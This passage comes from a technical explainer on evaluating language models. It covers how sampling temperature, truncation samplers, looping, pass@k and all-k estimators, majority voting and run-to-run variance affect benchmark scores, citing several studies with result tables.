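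Sampling lowered programming scores most, probably because one wrong name or bracket can break a whole program. It made little difference on MixEval, where answers are short. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares each reply with another model's, most models did slightly better with sampling. A general request usually has more than one good answer, so a less likely word isn't necessarily a mistake.

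The decoding method also changed some rankings. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B beat a smaller model, Yi-1.5-6B, by nine points with greedy decoding but trailed it by about one point with sampling. Anyone comparing the two models' published scores would need to know which decoding method was used.

Some of the GSM8K gap could come from grading. Song and colleagues used Open-Instruct, one of the frameworks that Cheng and colleagues later found to extract the last number in a completion instead of the final answer. If sampled completions are more likely to continue past the answer, more of their correct answers would be marked wrong. Song and colleagues also report two greedy scores for Qwen2-7B on a corrected version of MMLU, 64.4% and 61.0%. The model's average score with sampling was 61.7%, so whether sampling raised or lowered the score depends on which greedy score is right.

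These gaps may be smaller for newer models. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, the successor to Qwen2-7B, scored 93.5% with greedy decoding and 91.7% at T = 1 on a sample of 50 GSM8K questions. The prompt and grading differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Collapse above T = 1

La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with any thinking mode turned off. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. The table shows those six, followed by three of the others.

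| Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Completions that hit the length limit, T = 0.7 → 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% → 86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 10% → 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% → 43% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% → 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 47% → 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 0% → 29% |
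| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 2% → 9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 9% → 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 10% → 12% |

For the six models, the share of completions that ran to the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share that ended with a wrong answer stayed level or fell. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B started a sensible accounting calculation and ended with "sieve Con Palette sediment conduit France called coaching".

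For some models, the completions that still reached an answer were as accurate as before. At T = 1.3, 19 of Llama-3.1-8B's completions reached an answer, and 79% of those were correct, the same as with greedy decoding on the same questions. Hermes-3-8B's answers were 48% correct, compared with 64% for greedy decoding, so the higher temperature may also have damaged its reasoning in completions that looked normal.

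On GSM8K, which needs about half as many tokens per answer, only the two worst-affected Llama models lost more than 12 points. Shorter answers are a likely reason, though the problems are also easier. Gibberish usually contains a number, so the fallback rule on GSM8K extracted it and marked it wrong, while on MMLU-Pro the software mostly found no answer at all. The invalid-answer rate would therefore show the collapse on MMLU-Pro but not on GSM8K, whereas the share of completions that hit the length limit shows it on both.

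That share is ambiguous too, because a coherent completion can also hit the limit. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 completions without knowing which model or temperature had produced them. In that sample, all eight Llama-3.1-8B completions that hit the limit at T = 1.3 were gibberish, while all eight that hit it at T = 0.7 were coherent reasoning cut short. The limit on MMLU-Pro was only 1,024 tokens, and OLMo-3-7B reached it almost half the time even at T = 0.7, so its scores there are probably too low at every temperature.

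The software didn't cause the collapse, since Llama-3.2-3B lost about as much when run at full precision with a different program. Later training seems to matter, because Hermes-3-8B starts from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B but lost half as much. Hermes's training may have left wider gaps between the scores of sensible and senseless tokens, but nobody has measured this.

The sizes of the losses are uncertain because each benchmark contributed only 50 questions, with three completions per question at each temperature. The 95% confidence interval runs from 28 to 48 points for Llama-3.1-8B's 38-point loss, and from 10 to 29 points for Hermes-3-8B's loss. The MMLU-Pro questions were the first 50 in a file sorted by subject, so they were all about business. On a second set of 50 from all 14 subjects, Llama-3.1-8B lost 43 points, while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B lost 6 and 7.

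These findings only partly conflict with the flat results, because most of the drop in accuracy happened above T = 1. Renze and Guven also found that GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly above T = 1, reaching zero at about 1.6. Even the steadier models collapse when the temperature is high enough. Gemma-3-12B lost 3 points on GSM8K at T = 1.3, 15 at 1.5, 43 at 1.7 and 84 at 2.0.

An evaluator can check for this problem without an answer key by running a few dozen questions at both the planned temperature and a lower one. If many more completions hit the length limit or lack an answer at the planned temperature, the model is close to collapse.

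### What truncation samplers recover

Once a truncation sampler has discarded the unlikely tokens, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. La Rosa compared four samplers:

- *Top-k* keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- *Top-p*, also called nucleus sampling, adds up the probabilities from the most likely token downwards and stops once the total reaches *p*.
- *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.
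- *Top-nσ* works on the scores before they become probabilities, and keeps tokens within *n* standard deviations of the highest score.

Temperature changes which tokens top-p and min-p keep. With the three tokens from the start of this section, top-p with *p* = 0.9 keeps two at T = 1, because 0.67 and 0.24 add up to 0.91. At T = 2 the top two add up to only 0.81, so top-p keeps all three. Temperature doesn't affect top-k, because it doesn't change the order of the tokens. It doesn't affect top-nσ either, because dividing all the scores by T also divides their standard deviation by T.

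In the invented example with 50,000 senseless tokens, the chance of drawing one at T = 1.3 was 5.6%. Top-p with *p* = 0.95 would lower it to about 0.7%. The sensible token has a probability of only 94.4%, so the sampler would also keep enough senseless tokens to reach 95%. A 0.7% chance per token is still enough to spoil most long answers. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 would remove every senseless token.

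The measured results for Llama-3.1-8B look much like this. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, with each sampler applied after the temperature. The figures differ slightly from the earlier table because the Llama figures are averages over four levels of numerical precision and the other figures come from a second run.

| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Hermes-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7, no truncation | 47.8% | 42.7% | 60.0% |
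| T = 1.3, no truncation | 7.0% | 26.0% | 38.0% |
| T = 1.3, top-p (0.95) | 16.0% | 38.7% | 53.3% |
| T = 1.3, top-k (40) | 26.8% | 34.7% | 53.3% |
| T = 1.3, min-p (0.05) | 39.5% | 46.0% | 55.3% |
| T = 1.3, top-nσ (1.0) | 48.8% | 38.7% | 59.3% |

The best sampler for each model brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. This comparison favors the samplers because the best one was chosen after the scores were known. Choosing top-p in advance for Llama-3.1-8B would have recovered only 9 of the 41 lost points.

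The order in which software applies temperature and top-p can matter as much as the choice of sampler. At T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 37.5% when top-p was applied before temperature and 16.0% when it was applied after. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models, applies top-p first by default. Two evaluators could therefore both report "T = 1.3, top-p 0.95" and get scores more than 20 points apart.

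Truncation helped little when a model was already stable. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain for any of six stable models was 3.3 points, although the samples were too small to rule out a gain of up to 9. Earlier papers reported clear benefits from min-p and top-nσ, but at temperatures between 1.5 and 3, where models tend to collapse without truncation. Few accuracy evaluations need such high temperatures, at least when the evaluator draws one completion per question.

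### Loops at low temperature

Lowering the temperature makes senseless tokens less likely but can leave a model repeating itself. If the most probable way to continue a passage is to repeat it, greedy decoding repeats it, and each repetition usually makes another even more likely. Sampling gives the model some chance of leaving the loop. Suppose that after each repetition there is a 10% chance at T = 1 of sampling a token that ends the loop. That chance falls to about 2.5% at T = 0.6 and to zero at T = 0. Reasoning models are especially at risk because their long chains of thought offer many opportunities to enter such a loop. DeepSeek advises against greedy decoding for its R1 models for the same reason.

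Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 models at their default of T = 1.0, because it says it optimized their reasoning for that setting. It warns that lower settings may cause looping or worse performance, "particularly in complex mathematical or reasoning tasks", but gives no figures for the size of the effect. Evaluators who follow the older advice to use T = 0 for problem solving risk these problems when testing Gemini 3.

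The harm may well be limited to certain tasks. In their main comparison of 32 models, Pan and colleagues ran all the commercial ones at T = 0, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. It still had the second-highest rate of complete recall, and it recalled no correct answer, or gave a wrong one, on only 2.2% of questions. However, the warning isn't specifically about tasks like recalling obscure facts, and the researchers didn't test the model at T = 1.

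*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) measures looping in versions of Qwen3 that store each weight in 2 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the model less reliable. A completion counted as looping if it kept repeating the same 20-token sequence within a short stretch of text, and each completion could run to about 32,000 tokens. The scores evidently come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

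| 2-bit model | T | Accuracy | Completions with loops | Completions that hit the limit | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 16.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% | 30,140 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 17.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 28,814 |

When the larger model's temperature was raised, 65 fewer completions hit the limit, but only 22 more answers were correct. Each setting was run only once, so the gain in accuracy could be partly luck. The drop in completions that hit the limit is unlikely to be luck, because the rate halved.

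Changing the temperature recovered only a small part of what Qwen3-32B had lost to compression, though, since the model scored 93.0% at 16-bit precision and T = 0.6. The change did almost nothing for the 8-billion-parameter model, which looped on nearly every problem at either temperature.

Alimaskina and colleagues also distinguish loops that begin before the model reaches an answer from those that begin after. In the second kind, the model has put an answer in the required box but keeps checking or restating it and never finishes. The model can therefore lose credit for a problem it has solved, depending on how the software handles unfinished completions. As with gibberish at high temperatures, an evaluator who looks only at accuracy can't tell such a loop from a failure to solve the problem.

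### Does reasoning change the best temperature?

Models that do little reasoning before answering tend to do better on exacting tasks at lower temperatures. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write simulations of mechanical systems such as pendulums, vehicles and robots. A simulation counted as correct only if its structure, parameters and numerical results matched an expert's version. They tested six open-weight models at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1, using 50 types of task with 20 random variations of each.

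Temperature had almost no effect on two Gemma 4 models. With little or no reasoning, the other four models got worse as the temperature rose. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest of them, fell the most, from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1. A single wrong number or function name is enough to fail the task, as with the programs in HumanEval.

The trend reversed when the researchers ran gpt-oss-20b with more reasoning, which they did for no other model. At low reasoning effort, it did worse at higher temperatures, but at medium effort it did better. The researchers treat this as normal for reasoning models. Higher temperatures may make the model less likely to get stuck in loops, or more likely to try a second approach when the first one fails, but the study didn't test either explanation.

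La Rosa found weak evidence of the opposite above T = 1. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-8B fell from 56% at T = 0.7 to 46% at T = 1.3 on 25 MMLU-Pro questions, while with thinking off it lost about 3 points on the full set of 50. This is compatible with the earlier result, which only covers temperatures up to 1. A long chain of thought may need some randomness to avoid getting stuck, but it also has more tokens where a high temperature can cause an error. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because each result comes from a single model.

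Evaluators who compare a model with and without reasoning should therefore check whether the temperature also changed. Gerstmayr and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 without thinking and at their default temperatures, usually around 1, with thinking. Gemma 4 31B scored 81.1% without thinking and 86.0% with it, while Qwen3.5 27B scored 81.1% without and 76.7% with it. Because both settings changed at once, each mode would have to be run at both temperatures to show how much of each difference came from thinking.

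## Drawing several completions and combining them

Metrics that combine several completions can give very different scores for the same model. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model has a chance *p* of 30% of answering correctly on any one try, and the evaluator draws five completions.

| Metric | What it measures | Chance for this question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) | How often one reply is right | *p* | 30% |
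| pass@5 | How often five tries include a right answer | 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> | 83% |
| Majority vote of five | How often the most common answer is right | Chance of at least three right | 16% |
| All-five accuracy (pass^5) | How often five tries are all right | *p*<sup>5</sup> | 0.2% |

If *p* were 70%, the results would be 70%, 99.8%, 84% and 17%. A score "with five samples" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the metric.

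Pass@1 suits someone who reads a single reply. Pass@k suits someone who can make several attempts and recognise a success, such as a programmer with good tests. Majority-vote accuracy describes a system that draws several answers and shows the user the most common one. All-k accuracy matters to a company whose product has to handle the same request correctly every time. Drawing more completions makes the estimate of pass@1 steadier without changing what it measures. As k increases, however, pass@k rises and all-k accuracy falls.

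On a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to calculate each metric for each question and then average the results. Putting the average score into the formula instead can give a very inaccurate result. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks, where it averaged 22.7% with one completion and 47.3% with eight. The formula for pass@8 with *p* = 22.7% would predict 87%. The model had almost no chance on many of the problems, so eight tries at those added little.

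### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@5 is to draw five completions per question and count the questions with at least one success. This is right on average but noisy, because each question contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the HumanEval programming benchmark and what became the standard method. They drew *n* = 200 completions per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

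Suppose that *c* of the *n* completions are correct, and consider every group of *k* completions that could be picked from the *n*. The estimate is the share of these groups that contain at least one correct completion:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the total number of groups, and the numerator is the number of groups with only wrong completions. With *n* = 10, *c* = 3 and *k* = 5, 21 of the 252 groups have only wrong completions, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. If fewer than *k* completions are wrong, every group includes a correct one and the estimate is 1.

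This estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. Any group of *k* completions is itself a set of *k* independent tries, so the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. The share of all-wrong groups is an average over groups that each have this chance, so its own expected value is (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup> too, even though the groups overlap. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by adding up over every possible number *i* of correct completions. Their proof relies on an identity:

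$$\binom{n}{i}\binom{n-i}{k} = \binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{i}$$

Both sides of the identity count the ways to choose *i* correct completions and a separate group of *k* wrong ones. Applying it gives every term of the sum a factor of (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. The remaining factors add up to 1 because they are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in *n* − *k* tries.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> gives an estimate that is too low on average. The result, 0.832, would be exactly right if the model's true chance were 0.3, but the evaluator knows only that three completions out of ten were correct, and another ten might have included two or five. If the true chance is 0.3 and the evaluator repeats the ten draws many times, the unbiased estimates average 0.832, while those from this formula average only 0.760. The formula may be closer for any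 one question, but averaging over a benchmark does not remove its downward bias.

The shortcut is equivalent to picking *k* completions from the *n* with replacement, so the same failure can count twice. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when *n* is more than five times *k*. A developer who uses the shortcut could therefore raise a model's pass@k just by drawing more completions.

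All-k accuracy has a matching estimator, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) give in *τ-bench*, the paper that proposed the metric:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With three correct completions out of ten and *k* = 2, this gives 3/45, or 0.067. Squaring 0.3 gives 0.09, so here the shortcut instead overestimates how consistent the model is.

### When voting helps and when it hardens an error

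Voting removes mistakes that vary between completions, but a mistake that most completions share becomes almost certain. If a question has two possible answers and a model answers it correctly 60% of the time, the majority answer is right 68% of the time with five completions and about 98% of the time with 101. If the model is right 40% of the time, those figures become 32% and 2%.

A vote can therefore lower a benchmark score. Suppose a model always solves 40% of the questions and has a 40% chance of solving each of the rest, again with two possible answers. Its single-attempt accuracy is 64%, but its score under voting falls towards 40% as the number of votes grows.

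When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any other answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can succeed even at *p* = 0.3 if the wrong answers are scattered. If no two wrong answers agree, a vote of five is right 54% of the time (breaking ties at random), compared with 16% if there is only one possible wrong answer. Arithmetic mistakes often lead to different numbers, which helps voting. Multiple-choice questions suit voting less well because question writers usually choose wrong options that will tempt people, and these may attract most of a model's mistakes too.

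Voting can also find answers that greedy decoding misses. In the earlier duck example, greedy decoding always failed, although the correct answer, 18, was the most likely final answer. Each sampled completion had a 40% chance of ending in 18, compared with about 30% each for 24 and 26. Because this lead is small, accuracy improves slowly as samples are added. A vote of five would be right about 45% of the time, and a vote of a thousand nearly always.

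This advantage depends on the model being able to reach the same answer through different reasoning. If the model answers directly with a single token, a vote over many samples selects the token that greedy decoding would have picked, but uses many times the compute.

The technique grew out of chain-of-thought prompting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) replaced greedy decoding with a majority vote over the answers from different chains of thought. Accuracy rose on arithmetic and commonsense tasks for all four models in the study. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that PaLM-540B, a large Google model, scored 56.5% on GSM8K with one chain of thought and 74.4% with 40.

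The guide adds that accuracy improves steadily with the number of completions, with little further gain after about 40. This is roughly true of benchmarks like GSM8K, but not always, as the 64% example shows. To find out which case applies, an evaluator can plot the voting score against the number of completions and look separately at the questions where it falls.

### Why pass@k needs a checker

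A vote produces an answer without outside help, whereas pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct completion. Chen and colleagues describe this as having an oracle that already knows the tests. To measure how much the oracle improved the score, they drew 100 programs for each HumanEval problem at T = 0.8 from a version of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, with extra training on complete functions.

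| How one program was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single completion | 37.7% |
| Program with the highest average log-probability per token | 44.5% |
| Any program that passed the benchmark's own tests | 77.5% |

Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability under the model gained 6.8 of the 39.8 points between the first row and the last. Choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because the total favours short programs.

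More recent evidence also suggests that a model's confidence is least useful on hard problems, where it would help most in selecting an answer. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, compared right and wrong chains of thought from Qwen3-4B. On an easy competition problem, the model was clearly less uncertain about its next tokens in the right chains. On a hard one, where only 2 of 1,024 completions were correct, uncertainty did not reliably distinguish those two from the rest.

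Pass@k is a realistic measure for tasks where checking answers is easy and reliable, such as formal proofs that a program can verify. For a medical question or a legal argument, it measures whether an expert could find a correct answer by reading all k replies, which few users will do.

The checker also has to catch wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, and scores fell for nearly every model and every number of samples k. The largest drop was 19.3% for one sampled completion and 28.9% for 100. Weak tests affect scores more at large k because each extra completion is another chance for a faulty program to pass. If each wrong program independently has a 1% chance of passing, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will pass.

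### Guessing inflates pass@k

On multiple-choice questions, a wrong method often gives the right letter. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@5 of 76% and a pass@16 of 99%. On yes/no questions, five random guesses include the right answer 97% of the time. Pass@k on these benchmarks mostly shows whether a model varies its answers.

Something like this seems to have happened when Wu and colleagues tested models on Hi-ToM, the multiple-choice benchmark about characters' beliefs that Gong and colleagues also used. With 1,024 completions per question at T = 0.6, Qwen3-1.7B solved 37.0% of the questions and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B solved 71.5%. The smaller model probably scored higher because its guesses were spread over more of the options, while the larger one repeatedly chose the same wrong answer. It is unlikely that the smaller model is better at reasoning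 about beliefs.

Guessing can also produce correct answers to open-ended questions when k is large. Answers on the AIME, a math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but to address this risk, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 check the reasoning on every AIME problem that a model solved less than 3% of the time. When they raised the number of completions from 1,024 to 13,312 for one model, it reached correct final answers on some problems it hadn't solved before, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind those answers invalid.

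On multiple-choice tests, evaluators can avoid most of this by reporting pass@1 or a majority vote. If they report pass@k, they should include a random guesser's score for comparison.

### How scores grow with the number of completions

Chen and colleagues' main 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one completion per problem and 70.2% with 100. Three of their example problems show where such gains come from. The model's chances of solving them with a single completion were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten completions, it would solve the second problem 84% of the time, but even with 100 it would solve the third only 39% of the time.

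*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) extended such curves to as many as 10,000 completions per problem. The share of problems solved at least once kept rising, often roughly following a power law, and researchers began to speak of scaling laws for repeated sampling.

This smoothness comes from mixing questions of different difficulty. On a single question, the chance that all k completions fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>, which shrinks exponentially. But suppose that a benchmark's questions have chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of total failure is then

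$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

That is 10% after nine completions and 1% after 99, a much slower decline than on a question of medium difficulty. After the first few tries, most of the remaining failures are on questions the model has very little chance of solving. If it can never solve some questions, the curve eventually flattens.

The value of k can also affect comparisons between models. Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B, which is the same model with further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Polaris was clearly ahead with one completion per problem, but its lead narrowed as k grew, because the training had made right answers more frequent on problems that the original model could already solve occasionally.

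### The best temperature depends on k

The finding that temperature hardly affects the average score between 0 and 1 applies to pass@1. It doesn't carry over to the other metrics. The temperature section used two invented questions, which a model answered correctly with chances of 0.8 and 0.3 at T = 1. These are the average scores for the same two questions when the evaluator draws five completions:

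| T | pass@1 | pass@5 | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.07 |

As temperature rises, pass@1 barely changes, while pass@5 nearly doubles and all-five accuracy falls by more than 80%. Real answers are much longer than one token, so a real model might write gibberish at T = 2, but the opposite effects on pass@5 and all-five accuracy hold generally. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so all three metrics are equal.

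In experiments, the best temperature for pass@k tends to rise with k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) recommends 0 to 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.6 to 1.0 for pass@10 and pass@100. In that study, the prompt and temperature that gave Codex its best pass@1 lowered its pass@100 by about 43 points. In mathematics, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best at low temperatures for pass@1 and at moderate ones for pass@32.

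Wu and colleagues proposed drawing completions at several temperatures instead of one. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with 1,024 completions per question at each temperature above zero. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but the models solved some hard questions only at particular temperatures. When a question counted as solved if the model solved it at any temperature, the score was on average 7.3 points higher than with 1,024 completions at T = 0.6 alone.

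That comparison gives the mixture about twelve times as many completions. The 13,312-completion experiment was meant to address this objection. It used Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 and found no valid new solutions at a single temperature of 0.7, while mixing temperatures gained 6.7 points. That gain is two problems on a 30-problem exam, and the result comes from one model.

It is also hard to show that a question is solvable only at certain temperatures. In the paper's case study, Qwen3-4B solved a problem about the zeros of a function twice in 1,024 tries at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still have a 13% chance of failing every try at T = 0.9. With dozens of problems and twelve temperatures, a few such gaps will appear by chance.

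Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, settled much of this with far more data. They tested four models, the largest being GPT-OSS 20B, on programming, maths and Hi-ToM. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 completions at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, so they could plot each question's success rate against temperature.

These plots nearly always had a single peak. When greedy decoding solved the question, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. When greedy decoding failed, the success rate started at zero, rose to a peak at some positive temperature and then fell. For many easy questions in this second group, the peak was at a temperature very close to zero, perhaps because a little randomness was enough to avoid a single mistake.

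Orly and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide k completions among temperatures. For any fixed temperature, there was some k at which this mixture did about 10% better. But most of the advantage disappeared when they used one temperature for all k completions and let it vary with k. They give two reasons for this.

Dividing the completions among several temperatures leaves fewer tries at each. Suppose two questions peak at different temperatures, and each is solvable only near its own peak or at a compromise temperature in between. With ten completions and a 20% success rate at each peak, five tries at each peak solve each question 67% of the time. If the success rate at the compromise temperature is 12%, all ten tries there solve each question 72% of the time. If it is only 8%, they do so 57% of the time, and splitting is better. For low success rates, splitting is better only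 when the peak rate is more than twice the compromise rate. Among questions of similar difficulty, the good temperature ranges overlapped enough that such a large gap was uncommon.

The second reason is that, for a given k, only some questions are sensitive to the temperature at all. The paper defines the *hardness* of a question as the number of tries needed for about a 63% chance of solving it:

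$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A question with a 10% success rate has a hardness *H* of about 9.5. With ten completions, doubling a question's success rate from 5% to 10% raises its pass@10 from 40% to 65%. Doubling it from 0.05% to 0.1% adds only half a percentage point, and raising it from 50% to 90% adds a tenth of a point. The best temperature therefore depends mainly on questions whose hardness is close to *k*, the number of completions. As *k* grows, it depends more on harder questions, which tend to have a different best temperature.

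This makes tuning easier, because the questions used to pick a temperature don't need exactly the same mixture of difficulties as the next set. Most of the mismatch involves questions that hardly matter at that k. When Orly and colleagues distorted the mixture used for tuning, even the most severe distortions usually lowered the score by less than 10%. Spreading completions evenly over the temperatures, as Wu and colleagues suggested, did somewhat worse than a well-tuned single temperature but is a sensible fallback when tuning is impractical.

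Orly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no state-of-the-art system, so the best temperatures they found shouldn't be carried over to one. Their arithmetic about splitting and hardness doesn't depend on the model, but it does assume that the metric is pass@k. A majority vote or all-k accuracy would need its own search.

### Getting it right every time

Yao and colleagues proposed all-k accuracy because pass@k is the wrong measure for customer service. In their benchmark, τ-bench, a model acts as an agent for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes records, and has to follow the company's rules. The benchmark then checks whether the database ended in the one correct state and whether the customer received the necessary information.

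GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but only about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on just 2% of them (0.61<sup>8</sup>). So GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which the 61% doesn't show. The customer's words also varied between tries, so some of the inconsistency came from different conversations rather than different responses to identical text.

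*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing all-k accuracy by pass@1. For GPT-4o with k = 8, the ratio would be about 0.41. A ratio of 1 means that the model either always or never succeeds at each task. The ratio is useful only alongside pass@1, because a model that reliably completes 10% of the tasks and reliably fails the rest also gets a 1.

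Newer models are much more accurate on one try, but they are still inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

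The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 80.5% to 92.4% on this stricter measure, with an average of 85.8%. All five scored 100% on the corresponding at-least-once measure. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points, so models with similar at-least-once scores can differ widely in reliability.

The average all-4 accuracy of 85.8% is higher than the single-try scores might suggest. All-4 accuracy would normally mean here that four attempts at each of four variants were all correct, which makes 16 answers. If each answer had a 97% chance of being right and mistakes were spread evenly, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in a minority of families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

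Each family also started from a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. The 85.8% is a fair way to compare models on questions known to cause errors, but because of this selection it doesn't estimate how consistently they answer easy questions in general.

It also matters whether the failures come from repeated tries or from rewording, because rewording hardly affects an application that always sends the same prompt. Reporting all-k accuracy for each question alongside the family score would separate the two causes.

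## Chance variation between runs

Evaluators draw extra completions either to compute a different metric, such as pass@k, or to measure single-attempt accuracy more precisely by running the whole benchmark several times and averaging the scores. Averaging removes only part of the chance variation in a benchmark score, because some of it comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

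### Chance in the questions and chance in the answers

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its writers might have used. The score then varies because a different sample might have been easier or harder for the model, and because the model might answer the same question differently next time.

Suppose that a benchmark has *N* questions, the evaluator draws *n* completions for each, and the model has a chance *p* of answering a given question correctly. The variance of the score is

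$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nN}$$

The first term depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second on how random the answers are. Adding runs increases *n*, which shrinks only the second term, while adding questions shrinks both.

Take an exam with 30 questions, and a model that has a 90% chance of answering each of 15 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of the other 15. Its expected score is 50%. The variance of *p* is 0.16, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 for every question. These are the resulting standard deviations, in percentage points:

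| Source of chance | One run | Average of ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Choice of questions | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Both together | 9.1 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Averaging ten runs removes about two-thirds of the variation that comes from the answers, but less than a fifth of the total variation. A single run on 100 questions of the same kind would reduce the total to 5.0 points with a third as many completions.

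The first row applies if a developer wants to know whether extra training raised a model's score on this particular exam, because the choice of questions is then irrelevant. The last row applies if the developer wants to claim that the model is better at mathematics.

Evaluators can easily underestimate the standard error by treating ten runs of the same 30 questions as 300 independent answers. This gives a standard error of 2.9 points, when the uncertainty about the model's general ability is 7.5 points. Miller instead averages the grades for each question first, then calculates the standard error from the 30 averages.

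Treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. The reading comprehension benchmark DROP asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for DROP when grouping questions by passage, and 0.44 when treating every question as independent.

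### Small exams and published gains

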